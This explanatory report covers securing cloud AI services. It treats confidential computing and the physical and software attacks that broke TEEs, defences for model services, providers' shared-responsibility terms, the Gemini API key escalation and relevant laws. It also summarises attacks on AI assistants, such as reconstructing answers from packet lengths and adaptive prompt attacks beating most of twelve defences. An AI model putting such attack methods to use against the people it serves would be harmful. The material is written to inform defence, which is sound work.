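In the SageMaker AI training job, any code with the execution role's token could decrypt the data. Here the key service also checks which code is running, so a thief with a stolen token would have to run the insurer's approved software in a genuine TEE to get the key.

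The measurement covers only the software loaded at the start. If that software later loads a malicious pickle file, the attacker's code runs inside the TEE and can read everything there. The software therefore has to check anything it loads before loading it, for example by verifying a signature.

Attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection, is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client could verify a genuine server but encrypt its data to an attacker's machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Google's tools also use attested TLS, so the insurer should ask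 how they prevent this attack.

Encryption does not hide the length of an answer either. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on AI assistants that sent each token in a separate encrypted packet. Researchers used only the packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of the answers and infer the topic of 55%. A service can make this harder by sending several tokens together or adding padding.

### Whom the customer still has to trust

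The customer has to trust the chipmakers, their firmware, whoever checks the attestation and the developers of the software inside the TEE. The customer also has to trust the cloud provider not to physically attack the running machine, which is an assumption of SEV-SNP's design according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). The provider usually also runs the hypervisor, which the design treats as untrusted.

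This division is awkward, but it still denies many people access. If the TEE works as intended, neither an administrator who can log in to the hypervisor from home nor an intruder who has stolen that administrator's password can read the insurer's claims.

A TEE protects its contents from the host machine but does much less against an intruder who is already inside the TEE. At Hugging Face, the agents took over the nodes that ran the company's containers. If those nodes had been confidential virtual machines, the agents would have been inside them and able to read the data in plain text.

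### Hiding a developer's weights from the cloud

A developer that serves its model from another company's cloud can use the same design. It encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key in its own key service, which releases the key only to a TEE running the developer's approved serving software. The cloud provider stores an encrypted file, and its engineers cannot read the decrypted weights in memory. The serving software must have no function for exporting the weights. The weight enclaves in the SL5 Standard also run only authorised software, but they add physical security and limits on output.

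The developer wants to hide the weights from the customer, while the customer may want to hide its prompts from the developer. The software in the TEE handles both the weights and the prompts, so each side needs to know what it does. A measurement identifies the software version but doesn't show whether that version secretly copies prompts. To let the customer check this, the developer can publish the software or let an outside auditor inspect it.

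Attestation can also help with a problem from the first section: customers seldom know which model a provider is running. If the measured software checks the fingerprint of the weights before loading them, the customer has evidence that the provider has not substituted a cheaper model.

Like other ways of securing weights, this does not prevent distillation or protect copies kept elsewhere.

### Google's and Apple's systems

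Google Cloud offers confidential computing to its customers, and Apple uses it to run part of Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. The table shows three systems as the companies described them in June 2026.

| | Confidential G4 machines | Confidential Space | Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Customers run or fine-tune their own models | Several organisations pool data without showing it to each other or to Google | Apple answers requests too demanding for a phone or computer |
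| Hardware | AMD processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Supports NVIDIA Hopper GPUs | Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip |
| Who approves the software | The customer | The organisations that share the data | Apple |
| Who can check the attestation | The customer's software | Intel's verification service, for example | The user's device |
| Status | Preview | Generally available with Hopper GPUs | Preview, with some protections still to come |

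Intel's verification service is useful because it is independent of Google. Without it, a customer seeking protection from Google might have to rely on Google's word that the TEE is genuine.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* applies the same five requirements to Google's data centres. The system must not keep user data after answering a request, and it must enforce its guarantees technically. Nobody may have privileged access to a running machine, an attacker must not be able to single out one user, and outside researchers must be able to verify the software.

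To meet these requirements, Apple goes well beyond an ordinary confidential virtual machine. It treats the firmware, the host's software and the application code as parts it must secure and open to inspection. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host's software for this purpose. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of the fleet's hardware, and it can add entries but not remove them. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from the software that reads users' requests.

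Apple can require all this because it controls both the server software and the devices that connect to the servers. Its devices will not connect to a server running software that Apple has not approved. The insurer could copy parts of the design, such as keeping keys on a separate machine, but would struggle to get Google to build a special host system for it.

### What the protection costs in speed

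Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on one server with and without confidential computing. The server had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX.

| GPUs | Model and task | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), answering requests | About 1.5% |
| Eight | The same | About 3% |
| One, with unmodified serving software | Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), answering requests | 35–39% |
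| Eight | Models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters, training | 10–13% |

With confidential computing, GPUs calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Each instruction from the main processor to a GPU travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. A model needs many such instructions for every token. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, confidential computing made each step take 2.4 times as long. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as one unit reduced the slowdown to 4%. With this method and some software patches, the slowdown on a single GPU fell below 1%.

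Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds a delay that better software cannot easily remove. It slows training, because GPUs exchange a great deal of data during it. It also slows work with long prompts and short answers, such as summarising the insurer's claims, so the insurer might do better with a model small enough to fit on one GPU.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, and they did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. But tests on older GPUs gave fairly similar results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200 with Llama 3.1 8B. A customer with a few short requests may therefore see a larger slowdown than the headline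 figures suggest.

### Attacks with a circuit board

In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated TEEs by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory module and its slot. The attacker needs brief physical access to install the board and control of the host's software to use it, and a dishonest provider would have both.

| Attack | Equipment | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
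| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000, for older DDR4 memory | Extracted a signing key from SGX, an Intel TEE for individual programs, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | An interposer for DDR4 memory | Made several memory addresses lead to the same place, and extracted secrets |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000, for current DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
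| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts, for DDR5 memory | Read a protected virtual machine's memory and forged an attestation on Intel TDX |

The figures for WireTap come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit the fact that the server's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer who can't read the data can therefore still tell when a value repeats.

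Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this to steal the key an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestations. The signing software looks up values in a table, so the researchers built a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries and observed which ones the software fetched. Observing a single signature was enough to recover the key. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

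With this key, the researchers could sign a false attestation for any computer, even one with no TEE. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran GPU jobs without protection while appearing to use a TEE. An attacker could extract the key from a server they had bought, so physical security at the insurer's cloud provider would not prevent such attacks. The insurer's software would also have to check that the attestation came from a processor in the provider's data centre, as Chuang and colleagues recommend.

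*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness, which is that the processor can't verify that encrypted memory contains the latest data. The attack's interposer makes the memory module discard a write and suppresses the resulting error message, so the processor later reads the old data as if it were new.

On TDX, the attackers used this to interfere with page tables, which determine what memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's firmware normally clears a new table by writing empty entries. The interposer blocked these writes, leaving in place entries the attackers had prepared. Those entries let the attackers' virtual machine reach any part of the server's memory. The attackers switched a victim's machine into debug mode, copied its memory as plain text and restored the original settings, so the victim saw no sign of the attack. The Hacker News' *New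 DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that this attack worked only in TDX's default mode. But even in the stricter mode, the attackers could give their own machine the measurement of a trusted one, so it passed attestation.

### How the chipmakers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors.

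An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, too little for large models, while the server version supports a terabyte. Intel has discontinued the older version, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that customers cannot realistically expect a robust hardware fix soon.

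The chipmakers' position is consistent with their published designs, which leave physical security to the data centre. Guards and locked racks make it much harder for an outsider to install an interposer. But many customers buy confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud provider, which employs those guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues' list of possible attackers includes a rogue technician, a supplier who tampers with a server before delivery and a government that compels access.

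Apple's extra measures are more useful here than the standard product. For components that could leak user data, Apple's attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough to forge it. The hardware ledger could expose a fake server outside the fleet. It would probably not reveal an interposer in a genuine server, but attackers could not steer a chosen person's requests to that server if Apple succeeds in preventing them from singling out a user.

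### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks on TEEs do not require physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that reroutes data inside the processor. When AMD's security processor tries to set up the memory protections, its writes go to a device the attacker controls. The setup appears to succeed, but critical protections are missing, so a malicious hypervisor can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation.

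*SKYFALL* shows how privileged software on an AMD server can recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. AMD gave the flaw a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-40671, but it treats some other leaks as out of scope. For example, the TDXRay attack tracks which parts of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques involved as known behaviour that its own confidential computing technology, SEV-SNP, does not promise to prevent.

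Software attacks are in one way more worrying than interposers, because a remote intruder who takes over the host could use them on many servers. But they are often easier to fix. A chipmaker may be able to issue new firmware, and customers can refuse to send data to a machine whose attestation shows an old version. This check depends on customers keeping their rules up to date, and it would not have stopped TEE.fail, which extracted keys from Intel machines with a fully up-to-date status.

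### Calculating without decrypting

Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result. In secure multi-party computation, several computers work on scrambled shares of the data, and none of them has access to the whole.

Both are far too slow for ordinary use with large models. Zhou and colleagues found eight such systems for language models, only two of which had run a model with at least 7 billion parameters. One of these, PUMA, needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-token summary of one claim would take almost 17 hours. PUMA also relies on all three computers following its protocol.

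A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a provider prove that it ran the promised model without revealing the weights. The zkLLM system can generate these proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and each proof takes up to 15 minutes.

### Defences that customers can use on their own

Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 published defences for language model services and recorded, among other things, whether a customer could adopt each one without the provider's help.

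| Type of defence | What it does | Defences | Customers can adopt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware isolation | Runs all or part of a model in a TEE | 2 | 0 |
| Cryptographic inference | Calculates on hidden inputs | 8 | 0 |
| Verifiable serving | Checks which model ran or how many tokens it used | 4 | 1 |
| Runtime isolation | Protects cached prompts on serving machines | 2 | 0 |
| Differential privacy | Limits what an answer can reveal about any one record | 5 | 2 |
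| Prompt sanitisation | Removes or disguises sensitive details before sending | 5 | 5 |
| Model hardening | Changes the model so that it resists manipulation | 8 | 1 |
| Input and output checks | Screens or alters prompts and answers | 8 | 7 |
| Architectural isolation | Limits what an application can do with untrusted text | 4 | 4 |
| Provenance | Marks text or models so that others can recognise them | 4 | 0 |

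Twenty of the 50 defences are meant to protect customers from the provider. Ten of those use cryptography or hardware: the eight systems for hidden inputs, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and zkLLM. Customers cannot adopt any of the ten on their own, because the provider has to either run the protocol or switch on the TEE and let customers verify it.

Customers can use six of the other ten methods. Five disguise the prompt, for example by replacing names. They hide individual words better than the overall meaning, so a claim about a very rare disease might still identify the patient. The sixth, model equality testing, detects a substituted or altered model by comparing the service's answers with answers generated from the published weights. It needs only about ten samples per prompt, but it works fully only when the weights are public. It also cannot check whether the customer was billed correctly.

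None of the 50 defences in the evaluation deals with attacks that run up a customer's costs or with a malicious supplier of data or models. Researchers had tested only 15 on a real commercial service. Defences against manipulated prompts may be weaker than their inventors reported. In one study, researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

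No study in the collection tested whether a TEE keeps a customer's prompts secret from other customers when the software inside it shares a cache among them. The timing attack described in the first section might still work, because a TEE protects the cache from the host but does not change how quickly the software answers.

The finding about the ten protections applies to services where the provider runs the model. A customer who rents a confidential GPU machine and runs a model with freely available weights can approve the software and check the attestation directly. The insurer could summarise its medical claims this way, but it would have to maintain the serving software itself and could not use a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

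## Who must secure what: provider terms and public regulation

AWS, Microsoft and Google each publish a division of security duties in which customers have to secure more of a system when they control more of it. If the insurer rents a confidential machine and runs its own model there, it has to maintain the software itself, but if it calls a model that someone else hosts, the provider does most of that work. Public law adds other duties, some of which bind the provider regardless of its contract.

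### How the three companies divide the work

AWS says it is responsible for "security of the cloud" and customers are responsible for "security in the cloud". AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* divides incident response the same way, with AWS handling incidents in the Bedrock service itself and customers handling those on their side.

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts projects into five scopes. Scopes 1 and 2 cover finished products, such as a public chatbot. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on a model in Bedrock is in Scope 3. It is in Scope 4 if it fine-tunes the model, and in Scope 5 if it trains its own from scratch. In Scopes 3 and 4 the insurer has two sets of legal terms to check, because the company that made the model may not be the one that runs the service.

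Microsoft divides an AI system into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. A provider can also make one of its own controls configurable, which leaves the customer to set it correctly. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* assigns identity and access management to the customer in every arrangement. It is less clear about models that customers adapt on Azure. It states in one passage that Microsoft shares responsibility for their design and tuning, and in another that customers own both.

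Google Cloud takes responsibility for its infrastructure and platform, and makes customers responsible for their applications, their monitoring and access to their own data. Customers must also move to new versions of the prebuilt container images when Google fixes a vulnerability, unless they have configured the service to update them automatically. Google's and the customer's lists of responsibilities both include "managing access controls", which leaves unclear who should limit the rights of service agents.

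The table applies the three divisions to six duties that the earlier cases involved.

| Duty | Customer rents machines | Customer uses a training platform | Customer calls a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default roles | Customer chooses what each machine's identity can do | Provider sets the defaults; customer has to narrow or replace them | Provider controls its own service's roles; customer decides who may call which model |
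| Stored secrets | Customer | Provider protects any vault it manages; customer decides what to store there and replaces leaked keys | Customer protects its model keys; provider protects any secrets it stores |
| Training data | Customer | Customer controls the content and who can read it; provider secures the storage service | Model's developer, for the original data; customer, for anything it adds |
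| Fine-tuned weights | Customer | Customer controls copying and export; provider secures the storage service | Provider protects the stored adapter; customer controls who can use it |
| Logging | Customer, apart from the provider's record of control plane actions | Provider supplies the logs; customer turns on the optional ones and reads them | The same, including optional logs of prompts and answers |
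| Isolation between tenants | Provider | Provider | Provider, including any cache that customers share |

Only the last row has the same answer throughout. AWS operates the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, according to the *Security* page of its guide for building AI applications, and customers cannot operate them.

Customers can easily misjudge how much logging the provider does. AWS's *Layer 3* explains that its CloudTrail service records all calls to Bedrock's interface, but customers who want to record prompts and answers have to set up separate monitoring. Microsoft allows Foundry customers to keep their secrets in their own vault, which lets them cut off the platform's access at once, though this will not protect a secret an intruder has already read.

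Microsoft states that it does not use customer data to train shared models or give customers' logs and content to the companies that make the models. These commitments cover only what Microsoft does with the data, so the insurer still has to check which of its own employees can read the training bucket.

These pages mostly explain the arrangement. Microsoft's Product Terms set the legal rights and duties for its online services, and Microsoft updates the terms regularly. A customer that relies on a promise about its data should therefore keep a copy of the version it agreed to.

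### A default that the provider calls intended

Google described its service agents' wide access on Vertex AI as "working as intended", which left customers to limit that access. Google's division of duties partly supports this position, since it makes customers responsible for access to their data.

The argument became stronger once Google documented the accounts and a remedy, because customers could then learn of the problem and fix it. It does not apply to the token scopes on Agent Engine, which customers could not edit, or to the root shell on Ray, which they had no reason to expect. Unit 42 adds that even when a provider has documented a behaviour, its security implications may not be obvious.

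### A breach at the provider

Responsibility for the Fireworks breach seems easier to divide. Fireworks had to protect its internal credentials and the secrets that customers stored with it. Customers had to decide which keys to give it, restrict them, and replace them after a theft. According to Uber's notices, as summarised in Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), the intruders used the provider's own credentials to enter Uber's account there. Stricter password rules at Uber would not have prevented this.

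Customers could not replace a stolen key until they knew about the theft, and Fireworks alerted Uber two days after the intruder had read the drivers' data. A list of each party's responsibilities is of little use here without a deadline for notifying customers, which has to come from the contract or the law.

### A public key that became a password

Google Cloud customers use API keys to identify their projects when they call services such as Maps. For more than a decade, Google told developers that these keys were not secrets and could appear in a web page's public code. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, showed that this became dangerous because, once anyone in a project enabled the API for Google's Gemini models, the project's existing unrestricted keys could call Gemini too, and Google did not warn the keys' owners.

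Suppose the insurer has a map of approved repair shops on its website. Years later, an employee uses the same cloud project to try out Gemini on some claims. A stranger could then copy the map's API key from the web page, run up charges and read files the employee had uploaded.

Leon, of the security company Truffle Security, searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working keys of this kind. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* reports that another company, Quokka, found more than 35,000 exposed Google keys in Android apps, though an exposed key does not necessarily give access to Gemini.

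Leon reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google said the behaviour was intended. Truffle Security then sent examples from Google's own websites, and on 2 December Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug". In January Google classed the problem as a privilege escalation, a flaw that gives someone rights they should not have.

Customers could have met this duty by restricting their keys, and Google's console showed a warning when they created an unrestricted one. But someone who created a Maps key before Gemini existed could not have known that it would later need protecting from people who wanted to use Gemini.

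The owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop received a bill of about $14,000 and argued in a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, that the only effective controls were on Google's side. Limits in the shop's own application would not have helped, because the thief called Gemini directly. The owner named two measures that would have worked: restricting the key to certain services, and a hard spending cap. The first was available to customers, so the post goes too far on that point. It is stronger on the second, since according to the owner Google's budgets only sent alerts. (By November 2026 Google was recommending overall spending caps.)

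Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. Google planned to stop accepting any standard keys by September and replace them with keys limited to Gemini by default and backed by a service identity. Truffle Security makes a tool that finds leaked keys, so it benefits from attention to the problem, but Google's reclassification supports its account.

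### Can customers do what the terms ask?

Providers have good reason to leave many decisions to customers. Google cannot tell whether a file holds medical claims or which of the insurer's employees should read it. Google Cloud calls the customer the expert on its own security and regulatory requirements. Imposing one strict setting on everyone would also break legitimate uses.

Customers who don't want these duties can buy a more finished product. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with its ready-made Copilot assistants, move to a development platform only if those fall short, and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. Google supplies tools and advice to help customers with their part, an approach it calls "shared fate". Google Cloud (2025) divides its recommended AI controls into safeguards that need no configuration and optional ones for the customer to consider.

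Critics reply that a setting helps only customers who know it exists. Shparaga and Hasson, for example, call service agents "invisible" identities. Optional safeguards also mainly protect customers with enough staff to find them, and a small business such as a tyre shop is unlikely to have a cloud security team.

Customers cannot perform some security duties, however skilled they are. Zhou and colleagues conclude that protections deep in the service depend on the provider's incentives, because customers can add defences only on top of the interface they are given. The insurer can monitor its own requests, but it cannot inspect a shared cache or Fireworks's development machines.

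The disputes suggest that a duty belongs with the customer if the customer can learn of the risk in time and has a control that works. By this test, customers are responsible for choosing who may read the claims, but not for anticipating a new use for an old public key. The amount of work also matters, since Google could fix its key system once, whereas thousands of customers would each have had to find and restrict their old keys.

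### Laws that treat platforms as critical

A contract divides duties between two companies. Governments also set rules, partly because a failure at one large platform can harm people who never signed the contract. The table lists the main rules for platforms and model developers.

| Rule | Who has duties | What they must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large cloud and data centre companies, among others | Manage security risks and report significant incidents | Applies through national laws, which were due by October 2024 |
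| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and designated technology providers | Control technology risk; designated providers accept oversight | In application since 17 January 2025 |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations | Cloud services, except small ones | Manage security risks and report serious incidents | In force since 2018; wider coverage depends on a 2025 Bill and later regulations |
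| UK critical third party rules | Providers that the Treasury designates | Test their resilience and report incidents | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Companies covered by the final rule | Report major incidents within 72 hours | Passed in 2022; the duty starts with the final rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | In application since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
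| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers weight security | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a framework and report safety incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

NIS2 lists cloud computing among its sectors of high criticality. The directive's measures include access control, encryption, incident handling and supplier security, and a company's management must approve them. For the most important companies, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive defines a cloud service broadly, as on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A managed AI platform fits this definition. A service that sells only access to a model may fit too, but the definition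 does not mention models.

NIS2 requires measures appropriate to the risk, so it does not clearly settle whether a default role is too broad. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act explicitly requires products to come with a secure default configuration, but its main duties apply only from December 2027. It covers hardware and software products, and most services that run entirely in the cloud fall outside it.

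DORA would apply directly to the insurer if it operates in the EU, because insurers count as financial firms. The insurer remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it buys a cloud service. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, and each contract must cover matters such as where the provider processes data and how it will help after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the insurer also needs audit rights and a plan for leaving the provider.

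DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors designate technology providers as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It included no specialist inference providers like Fireworks or independent model developers like OpenAI. Supervisors can inspect a designated provider, demand information from it and make recommendations. They can impose daily penalties if it refuses to cooperate, but they cannot simply order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms suspend their use of the provider, which would also hurt the firms.

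The UK made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators more government support in emergencies but did not itself create security duties. In November 2025, the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to regulate larger data centres, companies that manage other organisations' technology, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

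Britain's rules for critical third parties in finance resemble DORA's oversight of providers, but they apply to a company only after the Treasury designates it. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had designated none, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged it to act on the major AI and cloud providers.

The US government classes information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, but that does not place a general security duty on cloud providers. The government relies more on the conditions it sets for its own purchases. A cloud service that holds federal data normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that checks its security controls. A company with no federal customers does not need this authorisation. The 2022 incident reporting law would apply more widely, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency missed the October 2025 deadline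 for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

### Laws that apply to model developers

The EU AI Act puts its strongest security duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

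The word "adequate" leaves much to interpretation, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. A developer that signs it has to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The developer should know everywhere it stores unpublished weights, restrict and monitor access to them, and have external testers check its defences. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. The code doesn't require a particular RAND level. Anthropic's stated security aim in February 2026 left out "sophisticated insiders", so regulators may have to decide how much protection against insiders is enough.

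This duty belongs to the model's developer. If the developer serves its weights from another company's cloud, it needs contract terms that let it meet the duty there too.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning and theft of confidential information. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for health insurance but does not mention sorting claims, so the insurer's model is probably not on the list. These requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest, so a company with a high-risk system needs to check which date now applies.

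California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and alteration by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer may comply by following a weak framework, though customers and journalists can see what it has committed to.

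New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal those laws.

### Who has to report a breach

Privacy laws usually require the company that decides how to use people's data to tell them about a breach. A provider that only holds the data must tell that company. This is why Uber wrote to the drivers and the state attorneys general, although the intruder had used credentials stolen from Fireworks.

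Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, if a breach puts people at risk, the customer has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator. The provider must tell the customer "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. A slow provider can take several days to do this before the customer's 72 hours begin, so the insurer has good reason to set a deadline in its contract, such as 24 hours.

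Under NIS2, a cloud provider must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, usually, a final report a month later. An EU regulation detailing these rules treats a suspected malicious breach of stored data as significant, even if few customers are affected. Where appropriate, the provider must also tell customers promptly if the incident is likely to disrupt their service. Under DORA, the insurer would file separate reports with its financial regulator, the first within four hours of classing the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

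Every US state has a breach notification law, and the deadlines vary. In California, a company that holds personal data for someone else must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026 the owner has had 30 days to inform the people affected, with exceptions for police investigations and for working out the scope of the breach. Uber dated its notice 32 days after Fireworks alerted it and 28 days after establishing that the intruder had reached personal information. Under a 30-day rule like California's, whether such a notice was late could depend on which date the count started from, unless an exception applied.

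These laws protect personal data, and a stolen model may contain none that anyone can identify. Newer rules cover model weights. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The part of California's SB 53 that covers stolen weights requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer whose shares trade on a US exchange, however, normally has to disclose the theft to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material.

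### What the frameworks leave out

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws with six security goals for model services. They examined the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and three industry lists of threats.

The missing goal was service integrity, which they define by two conditions. The statistical distribution of the answers a customer receives may differ from that of the model it paid for only by a small agreed amount. The charge must equal the published price for the tokens the service used. None of the seven groups requires that customers be able to verify either condition. Several cover malicious models or components from suppliers, but a provider can substitute a cheaper model without using anything malicious.

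The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. The insurer could learn from this documentation what a model is meant to do, but not whether that model answered a particular request. The insurer could sue over a false bill under ordinary contract law, but it would need evidence, most of which the provider holds.

Coverage of other goals is uneven. All three industry threat lists include attacks that run up a customer's costs, such as LLMjacking. NIST's profile for generative AI does not, although it has specific actions for tracing where content came from. The Chinese rules mainly cover content, personal information and labels for AI-generated material, and a 2025 national standard adds security requirements for training data and models. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly requires an organisation to have a process for managing risks,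 and a company could follow such a process carefully and still have no way to check which model it is using.

Zhou and colleagues rated what the documents require, not how well companies comply, so good coverage in the documents does not show that a service is secure. They also left out general rules for cloud companies, including NIS2 and DORA. DORA's audit rights could help a large insurer ask a provider for proof, but they do not let the insurer check each answer or bill.

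One proposal is for providers to log which model, settings and policy produced each answer, and to be able to show these logs to customers and regulators without exposing other people's data. The provider would have to keep the logs honestly or support them with hardware attestation. Billing is harder to check when a model reasons in hidden tokens, which the customer pays for but never sees. A system called CoIn can help verify the number of hidden tokens, but it needs the provider's cooperation and cannot confirm that the model named in the contract produced them.

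## Classifying and protecting a platform as core infrastructure: a worked example

Even after an organisation knows its legal and contractual duties, it must decide which of its systems need the strongest protection. Suppose a group of six hospitals wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's regular doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The group fine-tunes an existing model on Google's platform using 400,000 past patient notes, which produces an adapter. A hospital doctor checks and signs every draft, and an outside vendor grades a sample for accuracy. The group and its figures are fictional, but the controls are based on published guidance and the weaknesses in the earlier cases.

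### Is the project a high-value asset?

A high-value asset is a system or data set whose loss or corruption would seriously harm an organisation's main work. US federal agencies must identify theirs. Mulvaney (2018), then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replaced the government's single definition with three categories in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies by enhancing the High Value Asset*. An agency may designate anything that fits at least one.

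| Category | What qualifies | In the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Informational value | Information of high value to the government or its adversaries | Patient notes, which criminals could use for blackmail or fraud |
| Mission essential | An agency cannot perform its primary essential functions on time without it | The main patient record system, but not the new model, because doctors can write summaries themselves |
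| Enterprise essential | It serves a critical function in keeping the civilian government secure and resilient | The sign-in system that all six hospitals share |

The project qualifies because of its data. The hospitals could work without its model, so a manager who asked only whether they needed the project would have left it off the list. The earlier OMB definition, since withdrawn, included "unique collections of data (by size or content)", which describes the notes well. The federal rules do not bind a private hospital, and its legal designation is a separate matter.

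### Rating a system by its most sensitive element

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) gives a method for rating each part of the project. The hospital rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity (unauthorised changes) and of availability, each as low, moderate or high. "High" means severe or catastrophic harm, which includes deaths and life-threatening injuries. For each of the three, a system takes the highest rating of anything in it.

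Some patient notes record where a person is hiding from a violent partner, so the hospital rates their confidentiality as high. It also rates their integrity as high, because a model trained on altered notes might leave an allergy out of a summary and the doctor might not notice. Availability is low for the training copy, since the originals are in the main record system. It is moderate for the working model, because patients would go home later without it. The project as a whole is therefore rated high for confidentiality and integrity, and moderate for availability.

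NIST says password files and encryption keys need the same protection as the most sensitive data in the system. A credential that gives access to the notes therefore has the same rating as the notes.

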